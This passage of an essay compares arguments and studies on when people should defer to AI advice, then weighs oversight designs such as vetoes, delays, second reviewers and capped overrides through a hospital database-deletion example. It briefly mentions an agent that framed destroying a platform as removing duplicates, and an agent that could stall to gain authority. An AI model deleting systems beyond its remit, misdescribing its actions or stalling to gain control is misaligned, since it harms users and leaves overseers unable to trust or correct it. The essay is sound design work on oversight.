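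The next step is to find where the experts' information is useful. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish and tests whether human judgment can. It finds that human judgment can improve predictions for some cases that can be identified in advance, even when the algorithm is more accurate on average. This offers a way to give people discretion over some kinds of decisions without identifying skilled individuals, as in the bail court.

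Passing such a test does not prove that someone should have the final word. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on university advisers who had algorithmic warnings about struggling students. About two thirds of the advisers' interventions were of kinds that passed, but Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient for expertise. They also cite evidence that people are bad at combining their own judgment with an algorithm's, relying on the algorithm when their own information is more valuable and on themselves when the algorithm's is.

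A test on past cases can also go out of date. If designers add blood thinners to the score, the doctors may have little left to contribute, but a new drug could later give them information that no past case contained. A test on calm days cannot show whether an engineer uses her information well when she is frightened.

### Himmelreich's case for binding oneself

Himmelreich argues that people who oversee AI mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice less when it would help most. He thinks that decision makers who know their own limits should commit in advance to defer, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. If they don't, he argues, others may make that commitment for them.

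The evidence on Himmelreich's premise is mixed. In an experiment on exploring data, *Guided By AI* (2024), participants used 57% of the AI's suggestions in a hard task and 50% in an easy one, even though the suggestions were less accurate in the hard task. This small effect runs against his claim, but those participants could probably tell that their task was hard, and he is concerned with difficulty that people don't notice.

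In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With access to the AI, people almost never answered "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. This supports Himmelreich's view that people are poor judges of their own knowledge, but a promise to defer to the AI would have made them follow its wrong advice every time.

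His conclusion therefore depends on whether the AI is right in the cases that people wrongly find easy. If the engineer and the check are both wrong about an unfamiliar server, her promise won't protect anyone.

Binding others needs a separate justification from binding oneself. An employer can limit an engineer's authority because the employer gave it to her. Restricting a doctor is harder to justify if she has promised a patient to use her own judgment.

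A strict promise is risky in a broken-leg case. Odysseus's crew had wax in their ears, so if he had seen rocks ahead, they would not have heard him shout a warning. Similarly, if the change log proves that the check has mistaken an empty duplicate for the live database, an engineer who has promised to obey the check must leave a harmless deletion blocked until someone corrects the inventory. But if the check approves a deletion and the log shows that the server is live, an engineer who keeps the same promise will destroy the bookings. It is therefore much safer to promise to obey the check when it blocks a deletion than when it approves one.

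Precommitment also relies on people being calmer when they write a rule than when they apply it. A hospital that writes its deletion rules in the week after losing a database may let fear shape them, and engineers will then follow those rules for years. An expiry date would force the hospital to review them.

### Santoro's case for control at the design stage

Santoro reaches a similar conclusion by considering how little time overseers have. In low-stakes work, he thinks, human intervention can serve as a backstop because errors are visible, decisions can be revisited, and delay is tolerable. None of these conditions holds in combat. He therefore wants people to exercise control mainly when they design a system, and argues that last-minute intervention can't reliably rescue a badly designed one. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, likewise consider it far too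 late to exercise control by the time an AI system prompts its overseer to approve a specific strike.

Santoro's argument is about urgency more than stakes. Releasing a new AI model may be a higher-stakes decision than deleting a server, but a company can take a month to decide. His reasons for distrusting a soldier who has two seconds to decide don't apply to an executive with that much time, however much pressure she is under, though they do apply to low-stakes decisions that must be made immediately.

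Design-stage control can't deal with a broken-leg case that nobody foresaw. Suppose a soldier recognises the driver of the white van as the local doctor. No model has data on the man's face, and monitoring for systemic drift will not reveal one wrong target. Santoro's main objection is to an operator who knows no more than the system does, so he could accept an exception here, but that would require somebody to have the power to stop the strike.

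### Lange's case for weighing the evidence

Both arguments require people to put their own reasons aside. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines the best reason for doing so, which he calls the track-record argument: if an authority reliably outperforms you, you should replace your reasons with its verdict, since mixing in your weaker ones lowers your accuracy. Lange rejects this argument for AI because a system with an excellent record may still have missed a fact that you know, and you may wrongly assume it has taken that fact into account. AI systems also show few of the signs, such as hesitation, that reveal when a human expert is beyond her competence.

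In his view, the AI's output should count as strong evidence alongside a person's own. She should defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- She has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

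The last of these covers the broken leg, and comparing the harm from each possible mistake shows how strong such a reason must be. Suppose a block from the check means an 80% chance that the deletion is harmful, or odds of 4 to 1. If losing the database is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the engineer should go ahead only when the odds fall below 1 to 20. Her new evidence would therefore have to be more than 80 times as likely if the deletion is harmless as if it is harmful. A log entry, together with a direct search showing that the server contains no bookings, could be that strong, but a feeling that tonight resembles the last two false alarms could not.

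Lange's view is the only one of the three that handles this case correctly without an added exception. But he explains what a person should believe, which does not settle how much power she should have. A frightened engineer can find "recurring errors" in two false alarms and think she has met his second condition. Marcoccia's participants could have weighed the AI's advice against their own ignorance, but they mostly gave an answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the advice less and suspended judgment more, but they still suspended judgment far less often than people did without AI.

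An employer can help people weigh advice better by controlling when they see it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to estimate whether defendants would break the terms of their release. Each participant first made an estimate alone. In one group, a program then showed an algorithm's estimate only when the program predicted that seeing it would help, which was 37% of the time. Those participants were more accurate than people who always saw the algorithm's estimate, and they accepted 74% of the advice they received, compared with 31%. However, they missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break the terms, compared with 42%.

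### What each arrangement prevents

An organisation can combine these ideas. It can bind its engineers to a procedure, settle the procedure at the design stage, and specify in it what new evidence would justify an exception. The main arrangements prevent different errors:

| Arrangement | Error it prevents | Error it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Either party may stop, and both must agree to proceed | A harmful action that only one of them would allow | More needless blocks |
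| A delay before irreversible acts | A rash approval | Harm while everyone waits |
| A second human | A mistake caused by one person's state | Mistakes that both people share |
| A limit on overrides, with written reasons | Overrides based on a feeling | A good override that she can't document in time |
| Review sorted by stakes and reversibility | Inattention from too many requests | A dangerous action filed as routine |

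Letting either party stop an action works even when one of them is unreliable. Suppose the check catches 80% of harmful deletions and blocks 20% of harmless ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the engineer's. If a frightened engineer who catches 69% of harmful deletions and blocks 31% of harmless ones can also stop a deletion, the share of harmful deletions that go ahead falls from 20% to about 6%, while the share of harmless ones blocked rises from 20% to about 45%. If one deletion in ten is harmful and losing a database is 20 times as bad as a delay, her veto still lowers the total harm by about a tenth. The gain would be smaller if she and the check tended to miss the same deletions, as Anthropic's testers and classifier did.

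A delay gives people time to calm down and learn more. If losing the database is as bad as 200 minutes without bookings, a ten-minute pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of losing it by more than five percentage points. The hospital can often do better by making the action reversible. It could disconnect the duplicate servers now and delete them a week later, so that a mistake could be fixed in a few minutes by reconnecting them.

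A second human helps most if she is somewhere else, reports to a different manager, and sees the evidence before she hears the first person's opinion. Mou and colleagues suggest that their system could keep a separate record for each expert and send every case to whoever is currently most reliable. But if two engineers are going through the same bad night, bringing in a third person helps more than ranking the two of them.

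A cap on overrides does little without a requirement to give reasons. If the expert who disagreed with a rule in 20 cases out of 100 were capped at four overrides and used them at random, she would still lose 0.4 correct decisions, down from two. She would do better than the rule if she saved her overrides for cases where she had found a decisive fact. The override form should therefore ask what the fact is, where someone else can check it, and why the rule would have missed it. Writing "My manager is furious" would not answer any of these questions. The cap should apply only to overrides that let an action go ahead, because an engineer who had used up her overrides could otherwise be unable to stop an action when she needed to.

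Sorting decisions by stakes and reversibility saves people's attention for those where it can help. The check can handle deletions that anyone could undo in a minute, and someone can audit a sample later. An irreversible deletion of patient data should need a delay and two approvals. Urgent decisions may leave no time for a delay or approvals, so they need a third category with a default that people have chosen beforehand. The agent should not do the sorting. Grigorev's agent presented the destruction of his platform as a way to clear up duplicates. Several reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one, and Passi and Singh warn that an agent's small mistake can cascade through connected systems.

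### When stopping does harm

Letting either party stop an action is safe only if the stopped state is safe. On the night of the motorway crash, when losing a database is only twice as bad as a delay, the same frightened engineer's veto nearly doubles the total harm, and even a calm engineer's veto raises it by more than a third. This is because each needless block now does more harm, not because either engineer has become worse at telling deletions apart.

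Some systems are always dangerous to stop. Switching off a program that controls a ventilator can kill the patient, and holding fire can leave a ship undefended. Besides providing for a safe handover, designers can reverse the usual arrangement and require two people to agree before anyone shuts such a system down completely.

A refusal can be harmful in the same way. The hospital could let the engineer's refusal lapse after 15 minutes unless a second engineer renews it, so that one person's fear can delay a harmless repair but not prevent it. If the refusal lapses, the decision should pass to the second engineer and never to the agent. An agent that gained authority when time ran out would have a reason to stall, just as an agent that benefits from upsetting its overseer has a reason to upset her.
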